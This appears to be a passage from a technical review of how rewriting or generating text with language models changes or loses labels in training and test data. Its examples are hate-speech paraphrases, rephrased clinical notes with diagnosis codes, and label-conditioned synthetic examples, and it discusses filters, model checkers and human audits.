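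Llama-2 Chat 7B rewrote every post using two types of prompt. One asked for a paraphrase, and the other asked for a more informal version to counteract the model's tendency towards neutral wording. Each type had three wordings, each run three times, so every post received at least nine rewrites per type. None of the prompts mentioned the label.

A string-matching program then discarded rewrites that were nearly identical to their source. Next, a RoBERTa Large classifier trained on the source posts and their gold labels filtered the rest. The researchers randomly picked one remaining rewrite per post and left posts with none out of the new dataset. *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection* (2023), an earlier paper by Casula and Tonelli, had used the same kind of filter, with mixed results.

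The table shows how classifiers trained on the surviving rewrites did on original, human-labelled test sets. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Texts | Same corpus | Other corpus | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement, original | 2,161 | 0.779 | 0.661 | 0.519 |
| Multi-Domain Agreement, paraphrased | 1,444 | 0.779 | 0.680 | 0.508 |
| Multi-Domain Agreement, informal | 1,557 | 0.783 | 0.684 | 0.470 |
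| Measuring Hate Speech, original | 3,013 | 0.791 | 0.540 | 0.338 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, paraphrased | 2,435 | 0.787 | 0.629 | 0.351 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, informal | 2,587 | 0.793 | 0.606 | 0.359 |

On their own corpus, the rewrites matched the originals to within 0.004, with up to a third fewer texts. The rewrites also protected privacy. Using a search engine, an annotator found 60% to 62% of the source tweets that were still online by searching for their original wording, but none by searching for the rewritten wording.

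As in the paraphrase study, a classifier trained on filtered texts largely copies the filter, so the matching scores are weak evidence that the labels were right. The rejected texts are more informative. Between 95% and 98% of them failed because the predicted label differed from the gold label, and most of the others were near-copies. These percentages cover only the rejected texts, so they don't measure how often rewriting changed a label.

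A third of the tweets had no paraphrase that passed the filter, even after nine or more attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, that chance would be only about 12%. More plausibly, some tweets fail almost every time, however the model words them. The scores of a classifier trained on the same data imply that it contradicts roughly one gold label in five on unaltered test tweets. Many of the lost tweets were therefore probably hard for a classifier, and perhaps for the annotators, even before paraphrasing.

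### What a mismatch means

A mismatch can mean that the rewrite changed the label or that the classifier misreads the new wording. For example, the rewrite of the source post "This dude needs a tall glass of STFU" contains "a nice, big dose of 'shut the hell up'". The insult remains, but a classifier that relies on "STFU" might miss it. In the paraphrase study, Casula and colleagues suggest that their filter had overfitted the original posts and misclassified texts that differed too much from them. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026), which describes a system for detecting machine-written text, similarly notes that some texts whose labels a model persistently gives a low probability are mislabelled, while others are genuine but unusual.

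A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a share d of the rewrites in a two-class task have changed label, and the classifier is right about a share c of all texts, changed or not. Then

share rejected = dc + (1 − d)(1 − c).

With d = 0.10 and c = 0.80, the filter rejects 26% of the rewrites: 8% because their label changed and 18% because the classifier got them wrong. About seven in ten rejected texts therefore had a correct label. The filter still helps, since only 2.7% of the texts it keeps have a wrong label, compared with 10% before. With d = 0.48, close to the human figure for the balanced sample of hate speech paraphrases, most rejections would be justified, but 19% of the kept texts would still have a wrong label. The filter does worse if the classifier tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, such as missing sarcasm.

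*PADMÉ* (2026), which builds test data for models that grade AI agents, used human annotators to check its model-based filters. The filters raised the share of labels that matched the human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%, but 14 of 36 items that the first filter rejected had labels that the majority supported. With so few items, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half, though even a quarter would be a substantial loss of good data.

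Generating many candidates per post makes up for some of the losses. At least about a quarter of the hateful posts must have had a surviving rewrite, compared with the 5% to 12% that survived when each post had a single paraphrase. But extra candidates also give wrong labels more chances to slip through. Suppose that all nine rewrites of a hateful post have become harmless, and that the classifier mistakes harmless text for hateful text one time in ten. If its mistakes were independent, at least one rewrite would pass with probability

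1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61.

Rewrites of the same post resemble each other, so the true figure lies somewhere between 10% and 61%.

The filter was also trained on the posts whose rewrites it checked. It could therefore predict the stored label for a rewrite because the text resembled a post from its training data, even if the rewrite no longer contained the insult. Training the filter on one half of the posts and using it to check rewrites of the other half would remove this problem.

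Other filters replace the predicted label with a measure of closeness to real data. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) lists several, including similarity to the source text and classifiers trained to tell real texts from generated ones. In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) keep the generated texts that lie nearest to real examples of their class in a numerical representation of meaning. They found that this simple distance rule consistently outperformed filters with several criteria. The rule doesn't rely on a classifier's decision, but it too favours texts that resemble the researcher's existing examples.

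### Why a filtered test set is too easy

Casula and colleagues filtered only training data and tested on untouched posts. Filtering a test set in the same way would do more harm, because every surviving label would match the filter's prediction. The filter would then score 100% on that test set, however poorly it performed on real posts.

Other classifiers would also score too high, and their ranking could reverse. Suppose 100 test posts all keep their correct labels after rewriting. An old classifier gets 80 of them right. A new one gets 90 right, including 78 of those 80 and 12 of the other 20. If the old classifier is used as the filter, only the 80 posts it got right remain. It then scores 100% and the new classifier scores 97.5% (78 out of 80), so the better classifier looks worse. People checking the remaining posts would not notice the problem, because every label is correct.

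Keeping every difficult item can also leave wrong labels in the data. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for models that grade other models, found that the hardest items best separate strong models but are also the most likely to have wrong or ambiguous labels. The researchers checked 120 of 703 items by hand and found that the doubtful labels were concentrated among the very hardest items, so they removed only the hardest 5%. Checking labels before choosing the cut-off let them keep most of the difficult items that a classifier filter would have removed.

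### A language model as the checker

A language model needs no training on the source posts, so it avoids part of the circularity. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one in *Transplant Then Regenerate* to check a rewriting method called LMTransplant. The generator first writes a sentence to follow the source text and another to precede it. It then writes a new text to fit between them, using a prompt that states the original label. In one example, a question about the diameter of our galaxy becomes a question about the number of stars in it, and the label "numeric" still fits.

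An unnamed language model then chose a label for each new text from a list of class names. The table gives the percentage of its choices that matched the assigned labels. SNIPS contains requests to a voice assistant, sorted into seven intents.

| Texts | SST-2 | TREC | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 95.0 | 67.5 | 95.4 |
| Further real examples | 93.6 | 70.4 | 93.3 |
| Word-level edits (EDA) | 92.8 | 61.9 | 91.0 |
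| Back-translation | 89.8 | 63.3 | 91.2 |
| GPT3Mix (new texts from several samples) | 97.1 | 64.1 | 96.9 |
| AugGPT (paraphrases) | 93.1 | 67.7 | 94.3 |
| LLM2LLM (new texts based on a classifier's mistakes) | 94.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| LMTransplant, preceding sentence first | 96.6 | 72.8 | 91.6 |
| LMTransplant, following sentence first | 96.9 | 71.5 | 93.5 |
| LMTransplant, following sentence only | 97.5 | 71.3 | 94.4 |

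Wang and colleagues conclude that their method keeps labels consistent, but the first row makes this hard to accept for TREC, the question-type dataset. The checker agreed with only 67.5% of the gold labels on questions that had not been rewritten. Errors in the gold labels are unlikely to explain all of this disagreement. The prompt gave the checker class names such as "entity" and "description" without the guidelines that define them, so it probably separated the classes differently from the annotators.

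LMTransplant's questions scored 71% to 73%, higher than the originals, probably because the generator had seen the label and wrote clearer questions than people do. The clearer questions could also hide drift, since the overall score could still rise even if 5% of the new questions had changed type.

The row of originals is still the most useful, because it provides a baseline. AugGPT's paraphrases scored within two points of it on all three datasets, so this check gives no sign of the large shifts that people found in hate speech. Back-translation scored about five points below it on film reviews. Without the baseline, 72.8% on TREC would look bad and 91.6% on SNIPS would look good, although the first is above its baseline and the second is below.

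The result also depends on how the researcher asks the question. Wang and colleagues' checker did not see the proposed label. A model that is shown a label and only has to approve it may do so too readily. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If a label checker behaved the same way on data with 10% wrong labels, it would approve about 94% of all labels, and about 8% of the approved labels would be wrong.

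### What agreement between models can show

Khan and Misri describe a more careful check in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026). They had Qwen3.8-27B write short messages for a given answer, such as the department that should handle a complaint. The same model then chose an answer after seeing only the message and the options. They kept a message if this blind answer matched the intended one. A model from another family (Gemma 4 31B, judging by the name of a results file) then labelled the 1,065 held-out items. It agreed with the stored label on 96.5% of them and differed on 37.

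This figure covers messages that one model had already answered easily, so agreement on everything the generator wrote would probably have been lower. It also was not checked against human labels, and Khan and Misri say their study provides no evidence about them.

The 37 disagreements are still useful. A small classifier trained on the data was wrong on 40% of them, compared with 12% of the other items. On questions with named options, the second model also tended to choose the option that trained classifiers confuse with the stored one. This happened in 11 to 18 of 33 cases, depending on how strictly Khan and Misri counted, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Errors of this kind harm training more than random ones. Replacing 20% of the training labels at random lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing them with the most easily confused option lowered it by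 7.4. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Agreement cannot put an upper limit on the number of wrong labels. The total has two parts:

share of wrong labels = w + s,

where w is the share that the second model contradicts and s the share that it repeats. Here w is at most 3.5%, but s could be anything, because a shared mistake looks exactly like a correct answer.

Recent measurements suggest that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so using a more accurate checker does not necessarily make the check more independent.

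Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closest to the question of human labels. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. When all nine models agreed, the human majority still disagreed with them 9.1% of the time. Kohli summarised the overlap in their errors as an effective number of independent votes:

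effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, nine models are worth 2.2 votes. Choosing different developers barely helped, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed family lines. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which people differ, so the 9.1% would be too high for simple bank messages. It does show that a unanimous panel can depart from human judgement quite often.

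A second pass by the same model is even weaker evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. Even when at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Those questions are far harder than sorting complaints, but in both tasks a model that consistently misreads a text will confirm its own label.

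Labels that change when the prompt contains different examples are more useful for people to check than labels the model is uncertain about. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained classifiers on labels from Qwen2.5 models, whose errors were concentrated in rare classes. On a dataset of political manifestos, a classifier trained on the 7B model's labels had a macro-F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.79 for one trained on gold labels. Replacing the labels that the model was least certain about with human ones raised the score only to 0.62, while replacing those that changed with the prompt's examples raised it to 0.78. The second method may have used more human labels, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

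### How many texts people need to check

A human audit can estimate the share of wrong labels directly. If annotators check n randomly chosen texts and find a share p wrong, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 300 texts and 15 errors, p is 0.05 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small percentages, runs from 3.1% to 8.1%. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. If the annotators find no errors in 300 texts, the true share could still be about 1%.

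The texts should come from different source posts, because several rewrites of one post tend to share the same fault. Annotators should work from the original guidelines without seeing the stored label. They also need a "cannot tell" option, because without it a text that has lost the detail behind its label will look like a text whose label has changed.

A simple random sample can miss a problem in a small class. In a corpus that is 26% hateful, 300 random texts include only about 78 hateful ones. Checking 150 from each class is better, as long as the overall estimate restores the original proportions. If 20% of the hateful labels and 2% of the others turn out to be wrong, the overall rate is

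0.26 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.02 = 0.067,

or 6.7%, whereas the raw count would suggest 11%. For a dataset with 77 intents, 300 texts amount to about four per intent, far too few to judge any one of them. The auditor can instead concentrate on groups of intents that are easy to confuse, such as lost and stolen cards.

The audit also needs the control that the paraphrase study lacked: annotators should label the source posts too, mixed in with the rewrites. Suppose they check 300 pairs and reject the stored label for 24 sources (8%) and 39 rewrites (13%). The difference of 5 points is the part to attribute to rewriting. If they rejected 25 labels only on the rewrite and 10 only on the source, the margin is

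1.96 × √(25 + 10 − 15²/300) / 300 = 0.038.

The effect of rewriting is then between about 1 and 9 percentage points. An audit that can estimate a 5% error rate to within 2.5 points is barely large enough to show that rewriting caused the errors.

A second model can make the audit more efficient. With Khan and Misri's data, people could check all 37 disputed items and a random 300 of the 1,028 on which the models agreed. If they found 20 wrong labels among the disputed items and 3 in the sample, the estimated total would be 20 + 1,028 × 3/300, or about 30 wrong labels, which is 2.8% of the test set. People would still spend most of their effort on items on which the models agree, because only people can find the mistakes that both models made.

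## Clinical notes rephrased at scale, and the diagnosis codes they no longer support

If a patient's kidney disease is coded as stage 3b and a rephrased note leaves out the stage, the code is still true, but nobody can work it out from the text. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) studied this kind of information loss in 4.6 million hospital notes. Rephrasing barely affected predictions of death, readmission or payment group, but it clearly lowered scores on detailed diagnosis codes, especially when the model rephrased a whole note at once.

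The notes come from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases of de-identified hospital records, and include discharge summaries, radiology reports and doctors' and nurses' notes. Three small open models from 2024 (Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B) rephrased all of them. The prompt was an instruction to write a diverse paraphrase in the high-quality English of medical professionals, with no mention of any label or task.

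Each model rephrased the notes both whole and in chunks of about 150 words, cut at sentence boundaries. It rephrased each chunk without seeing the rest of the note. The original notes averaged about 300 words. The whole-note versions averaged 260 to 289 words, depending on the model, and the chunked versions averaged 315 to 482.

### Training and testing on the same kind of text

For each prediction task, Liu and colleagues trained and tested one classifier on original notes and others on rephrased notes, using the same patients and labels. Because each classifier was tested on the style of notes it was trained on, a lower score on rephrased notes points to missing content rather than an unfamiliar writing style.

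This design detects information loss but can miss consistent label drift, which a human reader would notice at once. If a generator always replaced one diagnosis with another, a classifier trained on its output would learn the substitution and still predict the right code.

The table shows the 95% interval for the original notes and the range of average scores across the three generators. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient who died (or returned to hospital) above a random patient who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. A payment group is a category of hospital stay that determines how much the hospital is paid. Diagnosis codes come from ICD-10, the International Classification of Diseases, and one patient usually has several.

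| Task | Text used | Classes | Measure | Originals | Rephrased by note | Rephrased by chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Notes up to one day after entering intensive care | 2 | AUROC | 0.858–0.888 | 0.861–0.879 | 0.868–0.881 |
| Readmission within 30 days | Discharge summary | 2 | AUROC | 0.566–0.688 | 0.564–0.637 | 0.618–0.654 |
| Payment group | Notes up to one day after entering intensive care | 369 | Accuracy | 0.308–0.321 | 0.299–0.315 | 0.293–0.309 |
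| Diagnosis codes | Discharge summary | 7,942 | Micro-F1 | 0.562–0.566 | 0.452–0.522 | 0.519–0.549 |

The mortality result is good evidence that the rewrites kept the main signs of severe illness. The readmission result is much weaker evidence, because the interval for the originals is so wide that a loss of several points could go unnoticed. The rewrites preserved performance on payment groups nearly as well as on mortality, although Qwen's rewrites lost about 1.5 points by note and about 2 points by chunk.

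On diagnosis codes, the original notes scored an F1 of 0.564. Whole-note rewrites scored 0.522 with Mistral, 0.458 with Llama and 0.452 with Qwen. Liu and colleagues report the drop as 4–10%, meaning points of F1. Relative to the original score, the drop is between 7% and 20%. Rephrasing the notes in chunks recovered 60% to 76% of the loss. Macro-F1, which weights rare and common codes equally, fell by a larger proportion, dropping about a third to 0.122 for Qwen's whole-note rewrites.

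Liu and colleagues also checked whether rephrasing made the mortality and readmission classifiers less fair. They compared patients over and under 50, women and men, and white and non-white patients. For each comparison, they measured the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, and the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. Neither measure changed significantly. However, they averaged the results over age, gender and ethnicity, so a change for one group could be hard to see. They also did not check fairness for diagnosis codes, where most of the information loss occurred.

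### Counting lost and invented facts

To see what had happened to the content, Liu and colleagues split notes into short factual claims. Let N_H be the human-written note, C_H the set of facts in it, and C_S the set of facts in the synthetic (rephrased) note. A text entails a fact (written ⊨) if the fact must be true given the text. Then

fact precision = (1/|C_S|) Σ 1(N_H ⊨ c), summed over every fact c in C_S,

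fact recall = (1/|C_H|) Σ 1(C_S ⊨ c), summed over every fact c in C_H.

Here |C| is the number of facts in a set, and 1(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Low precision means the rewrite contains claims the original does not support, and low recall means it leaves out claims the original makes.

An invented note reads, "Type 2 diabetes and stage 3b kidney disease. Fell at home and broke left wrist." It contains eight facts: diabetes, its type, kidney disease, its stage, the fall, where it happened, the broken wrist and which wrist it was. A generator rewrites it as "The patient has diabetes and kidney disease and broke a wrist in a fall. The fracture required surgery." The rewrite contains five facts, and the original supports all but the surgery, so precision is 4/5 = 0.80. It preserves four of the original eight facts, so recall is 4/8 = 0.50. A reader can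 still tell that the patient has diabetes, kidney disease and a wrist fracture, but not the type of diabetes, the stage of kidney disease or which wrist was broken.

Gemini-2.5-Pro split the real notes into facts, and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged entailment. Because this was expensive, the check covered only 25 notes and two generators. It included chunked versions only for the five discharge summaries longer than 2,000 words.

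| Generator and notes | Fact precision | Fact recall | Facts per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all 25, by note | 0.903 | 0.587 | 68 |
| Llama, five long, by note | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 |
| Llama, five long, by chunk | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 |
| Mistral, all 25, by note | 0.972 | 0.812 | 105 |
| Mistral, five long, by note | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 |
| Mistral, five long, by chunk | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 |

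Llama left out more than two thirds of the facts in long notes, apparently because it summarised them when the prompt asked for a paraphrase. The cap on output length is unlikely to have caused the omissions, since it was at least 8,000 tokens (word pieces) for notes of this size. Mistral summarised much less, which is consistent with its smaller loss on diagnosis codes.

Chunking raised Llama's recall on long notes from 0.309 to 0.794, while precision fell from 0.904 to 0.868. Although the drop in precision is small, at these rates the number of unsupported claims rises from about 10 in a whole-note rewrite to about 39 in a chunked one. For Mistral, it rises from about 8 to about 16. A model given only one chunk lacks the context in the rest of the note, and it sometimes adds plausible details to make up for it.

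The recall figures are rough because they come from five notes, so the diagnosis-code scores, from a cohort of 122,278 patients, are the stronger evidence of lost detail. Other clinical studies also found more omission than invention. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), models listed patients' current medicines from records in several formats, and precision was at least as high as recall in all 20 combinations of model and format. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians read nearly 13,000 machine-written summary sentences and found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%.

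Omissions are also harder to catch than invented claims. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that a clinician can check an invented claim through a link to the source, whereas a missing claim has no sentence to attach a link to. Language models have trouble finding omissions too. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed suspected omissions in 25 model-written accounts of hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 omissions that the OmitEHR system ranked highest, compared with 83 of those that a pipeline built on GPT-5-mini proposed. Both clinicians confirmed only 71 from OmitEHR and 17 from the pipeline, so even experts differ on which omissions matter. Fact recall avoids that judgement by counting every fact equally, so a diagnosis counts no more than the colour of a bandage.

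Model judges can also miss a changed meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made a single change to passages of scientific prose, for example to how certain or how frequent something was. When the surrounding text had also been reworded, four model judges wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often. A short checklist of the passage's claims reduced these errors considerably. Liu and colleagues' method should be less vulnerable because it splits a note into separate facts, much like such a checklist, but they did not compare Gemini's judgments with a clinician's.

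### What the models got wrong

One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, examined the unsupported claims by hand. Most came from misread clinical context. In one rewrite, a stroke described as likely in the original note became one confirmed by a scan. In another, the physiotherapist who had cleared the patient to leave became an occupational therapist.

Other errors involved numbers and time. One rewrite reported a patient's blood pressure reading of 142 as a breathing rate of 142 a minute. Another described a current smoker as a former smoker. Invented details were less common. One rewrite added the patient name "Mr. John Doe", and another added treatment with iron supplements for anaemia, although the original recorded only a blood test.

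Some of these errors change which code the note supports. ICD-10 has separate codes for current nicotine dependence and a history of it, so the rewritten note about the smoker supports the wrong one. The impossible breathing rate probably doesn't affect any code. Each error counts as one unsupported fact when precision is calculated, so precision is a poor measure of how many labels have become wrong.

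### Why coarse labels survive

A coarse label usually has several pieces of evidence in a note, and any one of them may be enough. A fine label often depends on a single phrase. Suppose each fact survives rephrasing with probability 0.587, Llama's overall recall, independently of the others. If five different facts each reveal that a patient is gravely ill, the chance that at least one survives is

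1 − (1 − 0.587)⁵ = 0.99.

A code that requires two particular details, such as the bone and the side of the body, remains readable with probability

0.587² = 0.34.

Facts in real notes don't disappear independently of each other. A model that shortens a note will tend to keep the main problems and drop the qualifying details, which protects coarse labels even more. Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the medical concepts in the two versions. The rewrites tended to add more general terms and to omit terms for body spaces, joints and medical devices. ICD-10 codes often depend on this kind of anatomical detail.

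The number of classes is only part of the explanation. The mortality and payment-group classifiers read many notes about each patient, so a fact missing from one rewrite could still appear in another, whereas the diagnosis-code classifier read only the discharge summary. Payment groups are not very coarse, with 369 classes, so the extra notes may have protected them. Rephrasing the same discharge summaries and scoring the predictions at each level of the ICD-10 hierarchy would separate the effect of the number of classes from that of the extra notes.

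### A true code without evidence

A test set might pair rephrased discharge summaries with the hospital's original codes. If a patient has ten codes and the rewritten text supports only seven, a model that returns exactly those seven has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7. Its F1 is therefore 0.82, even though it identified every code the text supports.

A model that reads the text accurately can score worse by following the coding rules. ICD-10 provides "unspecified" codes for cases where a detail is missing, so chronic kidney disease without a stage has its own code. If the model returns an unspecified code for each of the three missing details, it has seven correct codes out of ten, and its F1 falls to 0.70. Losing a detail has changed the correct label for the new text, so the information loss has become label drift. A less careful model guesses the three details from what is common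 among similar patients and gets two right. Its F1 is 0.90, so it ranks above the accurate model on this test set.

A rewrite can also add a disease the patient never had, and a reader who correctly assigns its code is then marked wrong. Chunking therefore replaces many missing codes with a smaller number of false ones. This is probably an improvement for a test set, but omissions may be better for a system that must never report a disease the patient doesn't have.

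A hospital's codes are not perfect labels for the original notes either, because coders can use the whole record and can make mistakes. Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, cite studies that put the median accuracy of human coders near 80% in some settings. As with the hate speech posts, an audit therefore needs the originals as a control, and should count evidence as lost in the rewrite only if the original contained it.

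Cook and colleagues, who work for a health-records company and a data company, avoided the problem by assigning codes after generating the text. A model wrote artificial patient charts from a set of codes. They then set those codes aside, searched each part of the chart for possible codes, and had a model select the ones that fitted and mark the supporting lines. Llama 3 70B, trained on such charts, scored an F1 of 0.864 for the broad diagnosis category, 0.704 for the exact code, and 0.629 when it also had to locate the evidence. Exact codes therefore remain harder to predict than broad categories, even when the text supports them. Clinical experts checked a subset of the labels, but they only approved or rejected proposed codes, so their review could not reveal codes that the process had missed.

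Missing evidence does less harm in training data. When Liu and colleagues added Mistral's chunked rewrites to the original training notes and tested on original notes, micro-F1 rose from 0.564 to 0.570. For 391 codes that occurred only ten times each in the data, it rose from 0.036 to 0.104. The experiment did not include a classifier trained on two copies of the original notes, so part of the gain may come from repeating the rare codes rather than from the new wording.

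### Rewriting the same text repeatedly

A dataset may go through several rewrites, for example when one team paraphrases records that another has already cleaned up with a language model. Each rewrite can lose information about the gold label but, by the data-processing inequality, cannot restore it from the text alone. When Liu and colleagues had models rephrase their own output five times, readmission prediction remained stable, while diagnosis-code scores kept falling, sometimes by a large margin, though without a sudden collapse.

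Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran such chains for 100 rounds. They took 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three sources: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1 8B or Mistral 7B repeatedly translated each English text into one other language and back. One article was about a lorry driver fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

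The researchers measured the damage with FActScore, which is the share of facts in the new text that the original supports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge. They summarised each decline as an average gradient:

| News articles translated through | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

The gradients are useful only for comparison, since a steady loss of 0.038 per round would take a score from 1 to 0 in 27 rounds. In practice, the worst chains lost most of their accuracy early. When Llama and Mistral alternated and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the score fell to 0.054 by the tenth round and 0.04 by the hundredth. FActScore also measures precision and ignores omissions, so a text reduced to one true sentence would score 1.

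Rephrasing within English caused a steadier decline, which had not levelled off after 100 rounds. This test used 30 news articles, and the prompt told the models to preserve the full meaning. Texts rephrased by Llama lost accuracy most slowly, and texts that passed between three different models lost it fastest.

In tests with Llama on 30 articles, a stricter prompt that forbade adding, omitting or modifying any detail reduced the distortion, as did a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random. In translation through French at a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, while at 1.0 it kept falling. Liu and colleagues used 0.75, so a lower setting might have preserved more of the hospital notes.

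Stable output at low temperature does not mean that the model has become more faithful, however. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), chains of 50 rephrasings without random sampling soon settled on one sentence or alternated between a few. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, switched between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Once a chain starts repeating itself, it loses no more information, but it also does not recover any it lost earlier.

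Low temperature can even make rewrites more likely to change how certain a claim sounds, an error that Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. In one example, a radiology report named a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause. Always choosing the most probable next word increased such distortion in every model family they examined, mainly by making claims sound more certain. US coding rules let hospitals code an inpatient diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as if it were confirmed, but don't allow this for outpatients. Dropping "probable" from a note would therefore damage outpatient labels more.

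### What larger models change

Liu and colleagues compared model sizes only on notes rephrased in chunks. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger relative of Mistral, scored 0.548 on diagnosis codes, almost the same as Mistral's 0.549. Mistral had lost just 1.5 points with chunked rephrasing, so a better model had little left to recover. The researchers did not test Mixtral on whole notes, where greater capacity would be most likely to help.

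Belem and colleagues tested newer models on 800 sentences from MIMIC radiology reports, half of which contained words such as "suggests". A single paraphrase changed the expressed certainty of 24% to 38% of the sentences, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model, had the highest rate, and the smaller Qwen3 8B reached 31%. These models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A language model judged the changes in certainty. It agreed with the human consensus better than the average annotator did, but the annotators agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25).

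*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the broadest comparison. It tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, asking each model to make a change and then undo it, such as splitting an account book by type of expense and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original document. The table shows the percentage of content that survived, measured by each field's own scoring rules.

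| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |

These edits are harder than paraphrasing, so the percentages don't apply directly to rewritten notes. They suggest, though, that one pass through a strong 2026 model would lose much less than Llama-3.1 8B did. Splitting long notes may still help, because after 20 edits GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. Nobody appears to have repeated the diagnosis-code experiment with a frontier model.

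Weaker models lost information mostly by deleting content, while frontier models lost it mostly by making content wrong. About 80% or more of the damage came from occasional large failures, so a check of a few rewrites could easily miss it. For diagnosis codes, an incorrect detail is harder to notice than a missing one, because a coder can see that a note omits the stage of a kidney disease, but a note that says 3a instead of 3b looks complete.

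## Examples written from a class name or a few samples

In the rewriting experiments, a person had labelled each source text before a model changed it. In regeneration, there is no source text, so the researcher names a class in the prompt and stores that name as the label of whatever the model writes. The label therefore records what the model was asked to write, which may differ from what it wrote. For example, a model asked for a tweet that expresses surprise might write "I got the job, I can't believe it!", which many annotators would label as joy.

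Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, describe two kinds of prompt. A label-conditioned prompt states the class first, for example "Please generate a twitter post with the emotion of" followed by the emotion. The other kind asks for a text and then its label, so the model labels its own text. They recommend the label-conditioned prompt because it prevents invented labels and lets the researcher set the number of examples per class.

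Even a generator that always follows the instruction can produce poor data. Let q(x|r) be the probability that it writes text x when asked for label r. A classifier trained on its output learns, roughly,

q(r|x) = q(x|r) q(r) / Σ q(x|s) q(s), summed over every label s.

Real texts of class r follow a different distribution, p(x|r), so even perfect label consistency doesn't show that the generated texts cover the range of texts people write.

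The wording of a generated example can also reveal the requested label. Li, Bonatti and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write questions about short passages, with the answer "true" or "false" fixed in advance. One question with the answer "false" was "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?", where "only" hints at the answer. When the prompt supplied a topic, 230 of 1,000 questions contained such words, compared with 31 in the real data. A classifier trained on the 1,000 questions had a macro-F1 of 0.19 on real ones. After GPT-3.5 reworded the questions without seeing the answers, the score rose to 0.77.

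Li, Bonatti and colleagues blame the hint words, but rewording only reduced the number of questions containing them from 230 to 208, so most of the damage must have come from other clues in the phrasing. Rewording also slightly lowered the scores for questions written with three or five real examples in the prompt, so it was not a general remedy.

### Ten tasks from news topics to humour

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested when generated text can replace real training data. For each of ten datasets, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 3,000 examples per class. The researchers gave it a scene ("Imagine you are a movie reviewer on the IMDB platform"), the class and a word limit, and regularly asked for something more diverse. In a second version, they added a few real examples to the prompt, newly drawn each time from a tenth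 of the real training data, and told the model not to simply rewrite them.

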